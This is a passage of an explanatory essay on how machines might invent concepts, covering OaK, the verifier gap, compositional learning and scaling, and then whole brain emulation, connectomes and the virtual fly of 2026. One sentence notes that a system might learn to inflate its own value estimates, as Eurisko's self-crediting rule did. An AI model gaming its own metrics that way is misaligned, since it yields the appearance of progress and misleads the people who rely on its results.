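Richard Sutton, one of Dohare's co-authors, proposed a different architecture in 2025. He called it OaK, for "options and knowledge". An option is a way of behaving together with a rule for when to stop, such as walking towards a door until it is within reach. The agent starts with no knowledge of its particular world and builds up concepts in a repeating cycle. For a household robot, one cycle might go as follows:

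1. The robot combines existing features of its situation into a new one, such as "the cup is in my hand".
2. It sets itself the subtask of making that feature true without giving up too much of its ordinary reward.
3. It learns an option that achieves this.
4. It learns a model of the option, which predicts where the option will leave it and how much reward it will earn on the way.
5. It plans with the model, so it can consider "pick up the cup" as a single step.

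The robot tracks which features prove useful, builds new ones from those and drops the rest. In OaK, the machine therefore invents concepts, sets tasks and decides what to keep. People did these three jobs for most of the systems in earlier sections.

Nobody has built the complete OaK system. The evidence for step 2 comes from a 2023 study in which Sutton and colleagues compared several ways of choosing subtasks in small simulated worlds. Subtasks that took the ordinary reward into account produced options that were much more likely to help with planning. OaK also needs a network that can learn indefinitely without losing plasticity, and a good way to generate new features in step 1, which is close to the problem OaK is supposed to solve.

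### Judging a concept before its tasks exist

OaK keeps a feature if it helps the agent earn reward, which works only if the feature starts to help soon enough. Cao and Yang use the term "verifier gap" for the general difficulty of judging whether something new is valuable, and they distinguish two forms. In the first, researchers know what success would look like but may have to wait years to test for it, as with a new drug. In the second, a new concept is valuable because of problems that nobody can state without it, so no existing test can measure its value.

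The square roots of negative numbers show both how real the gap is and how a concept can cross it. In 1545 the Italian mathematician Gerolamo Cardano used them to divide 10 into two parts whose product is 40, and called the result useless. In 1572 Rafael Bombelli tried them on the equation x³ = 15x + 4. It has an ordinary solution, 4, but the standard formula gives

x = ∛(2 + √−121) + ∛(2 − √−121).

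Bombelli showed that the two cube roots are 2 + √−1 and 2 − √−1, which add up to 4. Anyone could check that 4 was correct, so square roots of negative numbers had proved useful on an old kind of problem. Centuries later, they helped to solve problems in quantum mechanics that Cardano could not have stated. A new concept may therefore first prove useful by an existing standard. But a machine that dropped every concept without an early success would have dropped these numbers in 1545, before Bombelli showed their use.

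Cao and Yang suggest surrogate verifiers, easily computed estimates of a concept's future value. A system could test whether the concept shortens its descriptions or improves its predictions on unseen data. It would have to correct these estimates against real results as they arrived, or it might learn to get high estimates without producing useful concepts, as Eurisko's self-crediting rule did. Cao and Yang also suggest a population of explorers, some of which preserve apparently useless ideas, as scientists with unfashionable interests do.

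Storing rejected concepts takes few resources, so a machine could also archive them and leave them out of its ordinary searches. It would not have to predict perfectly which ones will matter, but it would need a way to detect when an archived concept fits a new problem.

### A ladder with an empty top

The scale on which Cao and Yang rank AI systems has four levels.

| Level | What the system can change | Examples |
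|---|---|---|
| L0 | Its answers, without a cycle of testing and improvement | Ordinary AI assistants |
| L1 | Its candidate solutions, which it improves against a fixed test | AlphaEvolve |
| L2 | Part of its vocabulary, within tasks and standards that people supply | DreamCoder, automated laboratories |
| L3 | Its vocabulary and its standards of success | None |

They write that "the top rung is empty" and argue that bigger models, more data and longer contexts improve search within a given framework but do not necessarily bring a system closer to changing the framework.

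Cao and Yang place systems on the ladder by judgement, without a test that another researcher could run to check the placements. Some systems are hard to place. The Red Queen Gödel Machine, a recent self-improving program, changes its verifier along with its solver, and Cao and Yang count this as partial progress. They acknowledge that their framework is mainly conceptual and needs controlled experiments.

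L3 is also a very high standard. A child who learns arithmetic from other people would be at L2, and most adults never invent a concept that changes how their field judges its results. If L3 describes something that humanity did over centuries, the fact that no single AI system has reached it is weaker evidence of a difference between machines and people than it seems.

### Building from a small basis

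Momennejad and Raileanu (2026), in *A Compositional Framework for Open-ended Intelligence*, emphasize combining a few units well. They start with a set P of primitives, which here includes learned units, and a set C of ways to combine them, such as sequencing, branching and repeating. The closure L(P, C) is everything the system can build from them. One operation that can apply to its own results is enough to make the closure infinite. For example, zero and "add one" produce all the whole numbers. Because an infinite closure is so easy to get, they look for the smallest P and C that cover a wide range of useful tasks.

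Their training method, next-primitive prediction, would teach a network to predict the next operation in a solution and how it connects to the previous ones, instead of the next word. The error is

−log P(pₜ₊₁, cₜ₊₁ | p₁:ₜ, c₁:ₜ, W),

where p is a primitive, c is a way of combining and W describes the world in which the agent is working. If many navigation solutions measure a distance, compare it with a threshold and then choose a path, the system would store that sequence as a unit. It would then imagine variants of worlds it had mastered, with different gravity or different rewards, and keep the unit only if it still helped.

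This gives the system a surrogate verifier that it can run on its own. But the imagined worlds are variations on familiar ones, so they can't show that a concept will matter for a completely different kind of problem. Momennejad and Raileanu report no trained system of this kind, but they cite evidence that language models already contain reusable operations, which researchers can find and switch on in the models' internal activity. If so, ordinary training may already produce part of what they want.

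### The case that larger models are enough

These proposals don't show that a machine has to meet every requirement inside one network. A language model can store concepts in notes, write its own tasks, act through software and laboratory tools, and send its results to a proof checker or an experiment. Its developer can then train the next model on the best results. Human mathematics also depends on learners who start again, as each generation learns the useful concepts from books and leaves most of the others behind.

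Recent evidence fits this view fairly well. On Asawa and colleagues' test, keeping the whole history in context beat purpose-built memory systems. On Epoch AI's test, models went from learning nothing from their notes to learning something from them within a few months. Absolute Zero trained a language model on tasks that the model wrote itself. Sutton argued in 2019 that general methods that exploit growing computing power tend to beat methods that build in people's ideas about thinking. Supporters of larger models often cite him, though he doubts that language models are the right general method.

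Cao and Yang mention a theoretical objection by Avestimehr and colleagues. If retraining never lets a system produce anything it initially had no chance of producing, the system can't discover anything outside its original range by itself. This may not restrict language models much in practice, because they usually give every possible sequence of words at least a tiny probability. A new concept might start with a probability of one in a trillion trillion, and the important question is whether intermediate discoveries can raise that probability enough for the model to find the concept.

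Retraining can also degrade a model. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models lose rare information and eventually produce nonsense. Keeping the original data and filtering the new results reduces this risk, but someone has to design the filter. At present, people at AI companies choose what goes into the next model, so retraining could add new concepts without the machine extending its concepts on its own.

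### Observations that would separate the two views

It would be useful to know how long models keep benefiting from experience. Epoch AI tried giving models 18 games instead of ten, but the extra games had little effect, and it dropped those runs in September 2026. If notes are enough, later models should keep improving over 50 or 200 games and rely on ideas they wrote down early. If more capable models still level off at about the same point, notes are a poor substitute for learning that changes the network.

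A second experiment could test whether ordinary retraining can turn the concepts a model invents into lasting abilities. Researchers could let a model work on a family of problems and define its own concepts, then retrain one copy on solutions that use those definitions and another on the same solutions with each definition written out in full. If the first copy solved new problems that the second couldn't solve even with ten times as many attempts, that would show that it can. If the two copies did equally well, the concepts would have added little.

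A test of the verifier gap needs a delay between choosing concepts and using them. In the first stage, a system would be given tasks that suggest 100 possible concepts, of which it could keep ten. One of the 100 would be almost useless in this stage but essential in a second stage, which the system would not have seen when it chose. A system that chose at random would keep that concept in 10% of runs. If successively larger models of the same design kept it in 20%, 40% and 60% of runs, Cao and Yang's claim that scale does little to close the gap would be hard to maintain. If the models stayed near 10% while their other scores rose, the case for a new design would be much stronger.

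## Copying a human brain instead

A human brain keeps forming new concepts for decades, and nobody had to design it. If engineers could copy one into a computer, they might get a machine that extends its own concepts even if they hadn't worked out how it should judge, store and reuse them.

### The argument for emulation

In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, researchers at the University of Oxford, published a roadmap for whole brain emulation. Their central hypothesis was that engineers would need a detailed record of the brain's parts and the local rules by which those parts change from moment to moment, but no theory of how people think. Similarly, someone who knows nothing about chess can copy a chess program bit by bit, and the copy will play just as well on any processor that carries out the same instructions. The record of the brain corresponds to the program, and the local rules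 correspond to the processor.

In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers argued that artificial intelligence is possible because the brain is a machine, people will eventually be able to emulate it, and an emulation would be an artificial intelligence. The same argument applies to concepts. If a copy of an adult's brain worked the same way as the original, it would have the same concepts and the same ability to learn, even if psychologists never agreed on how children come to understand counting.

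A copy that works in the same way as a brain must do more than match its outputs. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) calls a model a simulation if it only matches a brain's outputs, and an emulation if it produces them through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. The report's example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. It might imitate the writer's style and opinions well, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it would probably make something up. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it didn't.

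### From living tissue to a running model

Technicians first preserve the brain with chemicals that fix its tissue in place, so the original can't survive the process. In 2018 a team won a prize for preserving a pig's brain so well that its connections were still visible under an electron microscope. The result doesn't show that the treatment also preserves every molecule that matters for learning.

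Electron microscopes can show synapses, the junctions where neurons pass signals to each other, but the tissue must be cut into slices a few tens of nanometres thick. A human brain is about 93 millimetres high, so it would make roughly three million slices of 30 nanometres. One American project plans to image up to 10 cubic millimetres of mouse brain in five years, using two microscopes with 91 beams each. At that rate, imaging a whole brain in five years would take about 90 microscopes for a mouse and 240,000 for a human. (Zanichelli and colleagues estimate 40 to 50 for the mouse, perhaps because they counted pairs.) The images of a human brain would fill at least 2 zettabytes, about an eighth of the world's digital storage in 2025, although compression could reduce their size more than a hundredfold.

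Software then traces each neuron from slice to slice to produce a connectome, a map of the neurons and the connections between them. The software sometimes breaks one neuron into pieces or joins two that should be separate, so people have to check the results. In fruit flies, people spent about 11 hours on each neuron in 2018, but 19 minutes a few years later. Mouse neurons are larger and more complicated, and just the local branches of a difficult one can take 40 hours.

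A connectome shows which neurons connect, but it gives much less information about how strongly they affect one another. Some of this can be inferred from how synapses look. In one part of the mouse cortex, for example, larger synapses are reliably stronger. But when researchers activated neurons in a worm's head and measured how others responded, across 23,433 pairs, the signals often differed from those expected from the wiring. One reason is that neurons also release chemicals that act outside synapses.

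The next step is to simulate the neurons. In one of the simplest models, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, the voltage V follows

τ dV/dt = −(V − V_rest) + RI,

where I is the incoming current, R is the cell's resistance, V_rest is its resting voltage and τ determines how fast the voltage leaks away. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and resets. Under a constant current, V settles at V_rest + RI, so if that value is below the threshold, the neuron never fires, however long the current lasts. More detailed models divide each neuron into compartments and track the channels that let charged particles through.

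Nobody knows how much of this detail a faithful copy needs. Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates for a human brain ranged from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ operations per second. El Capitan, a supercomputer launched in 2024, is over a thousand times faster than the lowest estimate but would have to be over 500 billion times faster to reach the highest.

Finally, the copy needs a body, real or simulated, and something to do with it. Some researchers think the body would have to closely resemble the original, because people's movements are tuned to the length and weight of their own limbs. Others reply that people keep their memories and personality after losing a limb or getting an artificial inner ear, so a rough substitute would be enough if the copy could adapt to it.

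### Five animals compared

The table's figures come from Zanichelli and colleagues, except for the totals for the worm, zebrafish and human, which are their cost per neuron multiplied by the number of neurons. A GPU is a type of chip that also runs most AI models. The computing estimates assume simple neurons whose connections don't change through learning.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Activity recorded at once | Cost of the map | Computing |
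|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | All, in about ten animals | About half the neurons | About $5 million for the first | One GPU |
| Larval zebrafish | About 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, tracing still being checked | About 80%, roughly once a second | About $10 million | No estimate, because synapse counts are unreliable |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | All | About 57% of the brain's volume, with deep cells hard to tell apart | 33 person-years of checking for one brain | One GPU |
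| Mouse | About 70 million | 0.2% imaged, and a small part of that checked | About 1% | Over $1 billion for checking alone | A small cluster of GPUs |
| Human | 86 billion | 0.00007% imaged, with 104 cells checked | About 100 neurons from one probe | $8.6 trillion at $100 per neuron | 14,000 GPUs for one simplified model |

Computing looks like the smallest obstacle, at least for simple models. The cost of mapping has fallen 165-fold in about forty years, from about $16,500 per neuron for the worm to about $100 for the zebrafish. Mapping a human brain for $1 billion would require a further 8,600-fold reduction, to about one cent per neuron.

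Recording a brain's activity is likely to remain harder than mapping its structure. Living tissue scatters light, so microscopes can distinguish single cells only in the outer 1 to 1.5 millimetres of a mouse's brain. For mapping, researchers can slice dead tissue and scan it for as long as necessary. In mammals, they will therefore have to predict how most neurons behave from how they look, after learning the relationship in smaller animals.

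### What the fly's wiring predicted

The best evidence that a connectome can predict how a brain works comes from the fruit fly. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues built a model with more than 127,000 leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and about 50 million synapses. The connectome determined which neurons were connected and by how many synapses. Software predictions of which chemical each neuron releases determined whether it excited or inhibited the neurons it connected to. The only number left to adjust was the strength of a single synapse, which was the same throughout the model. The researchers set it so that strong activity in the sugar-sensing neurons made a motor neuron for the fly's mouthparts fire at about 80% of its maximum.

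They then switched neurons on and off in the model and compared the results with experiments on real flies. Of the model's 164 predictions, 91% were correct, including that a little-understood group of taste neurons inhibits feeding. This is impressive for a model with one adjustable number. But the tests focused on feeding and antenna cleaning, and the researchers had used the feeding circuit to set that number. The 91% would also be less impressive if many of the predictions were that a neuron would not respond, since most neurons don't respond to any given taste.

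The model leaves out a great deal. Its neurons are silent until something stimulates them. It has no direct electrical connections between neurons, because the connectome didn't include them. It also has no chemicals that change how whole circuits respond, as happens when a real fly is hungry, and its synapses never change.

Janne Lappalainen and colleagues took a different approach to modelling the fly's visual system. They fixed the wiring of about 45,000 model neurons but trained the properties of each cell type until the network could detect movement in film clips. The model's cells then shared several known features with real ones, such as a preference for movement in one direction. When the researchers changed the wiring or mixed up excitatory and inhibitory connections, the results got much worse. A connectome therefore seems to narrow the range of possible models considerably, even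 where it can't supply every parameter.

### The "uploaded" fly of 2026

In March 2026 the company Eon Systems announced that it had uploaded a fly. The company claimed to have connected a complete emulation of a fruit fly's brain to a virtual body and produced several behaviours for the first time, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. In the company's video, a fly walks towards food, stops to clean off virtual dust and then eats.

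Eon Systems makes more modest claims in its own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). The team joined Shiu's brain model, Lappalainen's visual model and an existing virtual body with 87 joints. The brain and body exchange information every 15 milliseconds, but separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, work out how to move the legs. A few of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands out of a fly's brain determine when the controllers make the body walk, turn or groom, and the team chose by hand how strongly each one affects the body. The visual model has little influence on what the fly does. Eon Systems also acknowledges that learning is "largely missing" and that the demonstration doesn't prove that structure alone can reproduce everything a fly does.

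Two weeks after the announcement, Bing Wen Brunton and colleagues showed that a virtual fly body could walk when attached to a model of a worm's nervous system, according to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. They trained an artificial network to turn signals from the worm's motor neurons into movements of the fly's legs. Realistic walking is therefore very weak evidence that a model has a fly's brain. Benjamin Cowley, who was not involved, suggests checking whether a randomly connected network could produce the same behaviour.

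The Transmitter says Eon also used deep reinforcement learning to join its parts, but the company describes imitation training and hand-chosen links. The criticism applies to the walking either way. It applies less to the decision to feed or groom, because the brain model had already passed some tests of those circuits without a body. Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload* gives the accuracy in those tests as 95%, but Zanichelli and colleagues report 91%.

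Shiu, who is now Eon's head of engineering, told the magazine that the model is "not a full blown copy of a fly" and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model. He also co-wrote the 2025 report on brain emulation and declared in it that he holds shares in Eon. By that report's definition, the virtual fly doesn't emulate walking, because its leg movements have different causes from a real fly's.

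A model of the brain alone may also leave out too much of the animal. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* reports on a map of the fly's entire nervous system, published in *Nature* in June 2026. The map suggests that many local circuits control behaviour together, rather than one centre in the brain. Eon's model doesn't include the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord.

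### A copy that couldn't learn

The fixed synapses matter more for concept learning than any of these omissions. When people learn something lasting, connections between their neurons become stronger or weaker, and some appear or disappear. A copied brain with fixed connections might still have the concepts of number and debt, and it could combine them in a new way while thinking about them. But it would lose the combination as soon as its attention moved on, and so could never build on it.

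The closest human comparison is Henry Molaison, who had parts of both sides of his brain removed in 1953 to treat epilepsy. He could still talk, reason and recall much of his earlier life, but he formed almost no lasting memories of new facts or events. He did get better at tracing a star that he could see only in a mirror, though he didn't remember practising. A copy with fixed connections wouldn't improve even at that. It would also have trouble getting used to an unfamiliar body, so the argument that a rough substitute is good enough also depends on the copy being able to learn.

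Such a copy could write down its ideas and reread them, like a language model that keeps notes. Engineers could also change its connections with the methods they use to train artificial networks. But they would have to choose what it learned from, decide what counted as success and prevent it from forgetting, all of which emulation was supposed to make unnecessary.

The computing estimates in the table don't cover learning. Even the more detailed of the two models that Zanichelli and colleagues used includes only changes that fade within seconds, and they state that such emulations could not form new memories. Sandberg and Bostrom's argument does cover learning, because the local rules that an emulation needs include the rules by which synapses change, but neuroscientists don't yet know those rules well enough.

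### How synapses change

Researchers have studied lasting changes in synapses since at least 1973, when Tim Bliss and Terje Lømo reported that bursts of stimulation could strengthen connections in a rabbit's brain for hours. Later experiments showed that timing matters. If Δt is the time from the sending neuron's signal to the receiving neuron's, a common rule for the change in strength is

Δw = A₊ exp(−Δt/τ₊) if Δt > 0, and Δw = −A₋ exp(Δt/τ₋) if Δt < 0.

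A synapse therefore becomes stronger if its signal arrives just before the receiving neuron fires, and weaker if it arrives just after. The effect disappears when the gap is much longer than τ₊ or τ₋, which are typically tens of milliseconds.

This rule is too simple to predict what happens when neurons fire in rapid bursts. In 2017 Katie Bittner and colleagues found another kind of change in the mouse hippocampus, a region important for memory, where a single event could strengthen synapses that were active seconds before or after it. An emulation may need several rules for different kinds of synapse, and it would have to model when chemicals such as dopamine turn those rules on.

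Small errors in a rule for changing synapses can add up. Suppose a real synapse gets 1% stronger after some events and 1% weaker after others. After 1,000 events of each kind, it has about 90% of its original strength. If the emulation strengthens the synapse by 1.1% each time instead of 1%, the synapse ends up at 2.4 times its original strength. Real brains have ways of preventing runaway growth, and an emulation could include them, but someone would have to measure those rules too.

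A single connectome can't reveal these rules, because it shows one moment in the life of an animal that is now dead. Researchers can watch some synapses in living mice appear and disappear over several weeks, but only in a tiny part of the brain. They have also mapped the wiring of worms at five stages of development, but used a different animal for each stage. Adult worms of the same age can differ in 40% to 50% of their synaptic connections, so it is hard to tell which differences come from development. For larval zebrafish, Zanichelli and colleagues found no substantial data on changes in wiring.

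One way around this would be to train some flies, leave others untrained, and compare their connectomes. Because individual flies differ, the comparison would need many of them. At 33 person-years of checking per brain, ten trained and ten untrained flies would take 660 person-years, unless better software reduced the work.

### An infant's brain, or parts of a brain

Copying an infant's brain would be a way to get Turing's child machine without writing its program. The copy would start with whatever concepts infants have and learn the rest from experience, so it would be easier to tell which concepts it had learned. A newborn's brain has roughly a third of an adult's volume, so it would be cheaper to scan.

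An infant depends on changes in its brain far more than an adult does. Its brain is still growing, forming vast numbers of synapses and removing many of them. The cerebellum, which eventually contains about 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons, gains many of them after birth. If an emulation's learning rule were slightly wrong, a copied adult might still have its existing concepts, but a copied infant might never acquire them.

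It would also need carers and a lot of time. In 2021 researchers reported a simulation of 68 billion neurons in the human cerebellum that ran 578 times slower than real time on Japan's K computer. At that speed, a copied newborn would take about 2,000 years to reach three and a half, the age at which children usually understand counting. El Capitan has about 150 times the K computer's processing power, which might cut this to 13 years if memory and communication between chips kept up with the faster processing. If the copy could suffer, the experimenters would be raising a child who might be in distress for reasons they couldn't identify.

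Engineers could instead borrow individual mechanisms from the brain. The design of networks that recognise images by processing small overlapping patches came partly from studies of vision in cats. Replay, which helps artificial networks keep old skills, resembles activity in the brains of sleeping rats, where cells that fired along a route fire again in the same order. A borrowed mechanism is easy to test because researchers can compare the same machine with and without it.

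This approach takes far fewer resources than copying a whole brain, but it loses emulation's main advantage, which is that no one has to understand which mechanisms matter. Some mechanisms may also work only in combination. For example, artificial networks that learn only from the timing of signals have generally done worse on standard tests than networks trained in the usual way.

### How the two routes compare

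Researchers could emulate a brain without defining *number* or explaining analogy, but they would need to know much more about cells, including which channels, chemicals and learning rules a copy needs. Artificial networks also form concepts without anyone having a theory of thought. The distinctive advantage of emulation is that the brain being copied is known to keep learning.

The learning route has far better data. Text and video are plentiful, and a program such as DreamCoder needs only a few hundred tasks. Data on living brains are scarce even for the worm. Quilee Simeon's group trained networks on recordings from 284 worms and could predict the worms' brain activity about 20 steps ahead. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that predicting 180 steps would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms. A biophysical model might need fewer if it builds in what is known about neurons.

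The time and money each route would take are hard to compare because neither has a finished design. DreamCoder learned its basic programming functions in less than a week, while just checking a mouse connectome could cost over $1 billion. But DreamCoder covers a few narrow fields, and a copy of a human brain would start with all of an adult's knowledge. Emulation has also received much less effort than artificial intelligence. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation.

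A clear advantage of an emulation is that it can be tested against the original brain. ZAPBench, a benchmark for larval zebrafish, tests how well models predict 30 seconds of activity in more than 70,000 neurons from the previous 10 seconds. Because a brain never responds in exactly the same way twice, Sandberg and Bostrom proposed accepting errors smaller than this natural variation. Anthony Zador and colleagues would rather test whether a virtual animal behaves like a real one in new surroundings.

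Neither test is enough to assess concept learning. Scanning destroys the original, so researchers couldn't teach a person and her copy the same new idea and compare them. They could check whether the copy learned about as quickly as other people and made similar mistakes, but judging whether it had formed a valuable new concept would be as hard as it is with any other machine. Even a perfect copy of a typical adult might learn a great deal from others and still add nothing to human knowledge.

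So far, the learning route has produced programs that build concepts on top of earlier ones, although people chose the tasks. No model of a brain has come close to that. A map of the worm's wiring has been available since 1986, and real worms can learn to associate a smell with food. Yet learning is still a future goal for OpenWorm, a project that began building a virtual worm in 2011. A 2024 model called BAAIWorm moves towards food in a realistic zigzag, but it includes only 136 of the worm's 300 neurons.

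### The case for greater optimism

Supporters of emulation can reply that the worm is a misleading guide to larger brains. Its neurons mostly use graded signals instead of the brief spikes common in larger animals, are hard to record because the worm's body keeps bending, and rely heavily on chemicals that act outside synapses. The fly model did surprisingly well with much simpler assumptions. If such assumptions also work for larger brains, the computing needs will be near the low end of the estimates, and researchers won't have to measure every property of every cell.

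Mapping may also get cheaper much faster than it has in the past. In 2025 Michał Januszewski and colleagues reported that an AI system called PATHFINDER sped up checking by a factor of 84 on high-quality images, though other groups have yet to confirm that it works as well on different data. Another technique gives each neuron its own combination of proteins, so software can match its pieces even across a gap. Progress on AI would therefore bring emulation closer too.

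Copying a brain's ability to learn may not require studying every one of the roughly 164 trillion synapses in the human cortex, because synapses of the same type probably follow similar learning rules. If there were 100 types of neuron, there would be at most 10,000 combinations of sender and receiver, and researchers could study a sample of synapses from each. A copy also might not need exactly the original person's rules. People differ from one another and nearly all learn to count, so human learning must tolerate some variation.

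These replies make emulation look more feasible, but the measurements are still missing. The number of cell types could be much larger than 100, and the same synapse may follow different rules at different times. The variation among people's brains also doesn't show how large an error a copy could tolerate, because it includes only brains that developed successfully.

A stronger reply is that emulation could be informative long before anyone copies a person. Researchers could remove a mechanism from a model and measure the effect, which they can't ethically do with a child. Flies would be a good place to start, because they learn to avoid a smell paired with an electric shock, and biologists know the main circuit involved and the part that dopamine plays in changing its synapses. Researchers could add that learning rule to the connectome model, train the virtual fly on one pair of smells,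 and see whether it makes the same mistakes as real flies when it encounters new smells. They should also give the rule to a network with shuffled wiring, as Cowley's suggestion implies. If the model with the real wiring learned like a fly and the shuffled one didn't, that would be the first good evidence that a copied brain can keep an animal's way of learning as well as its existing responses.
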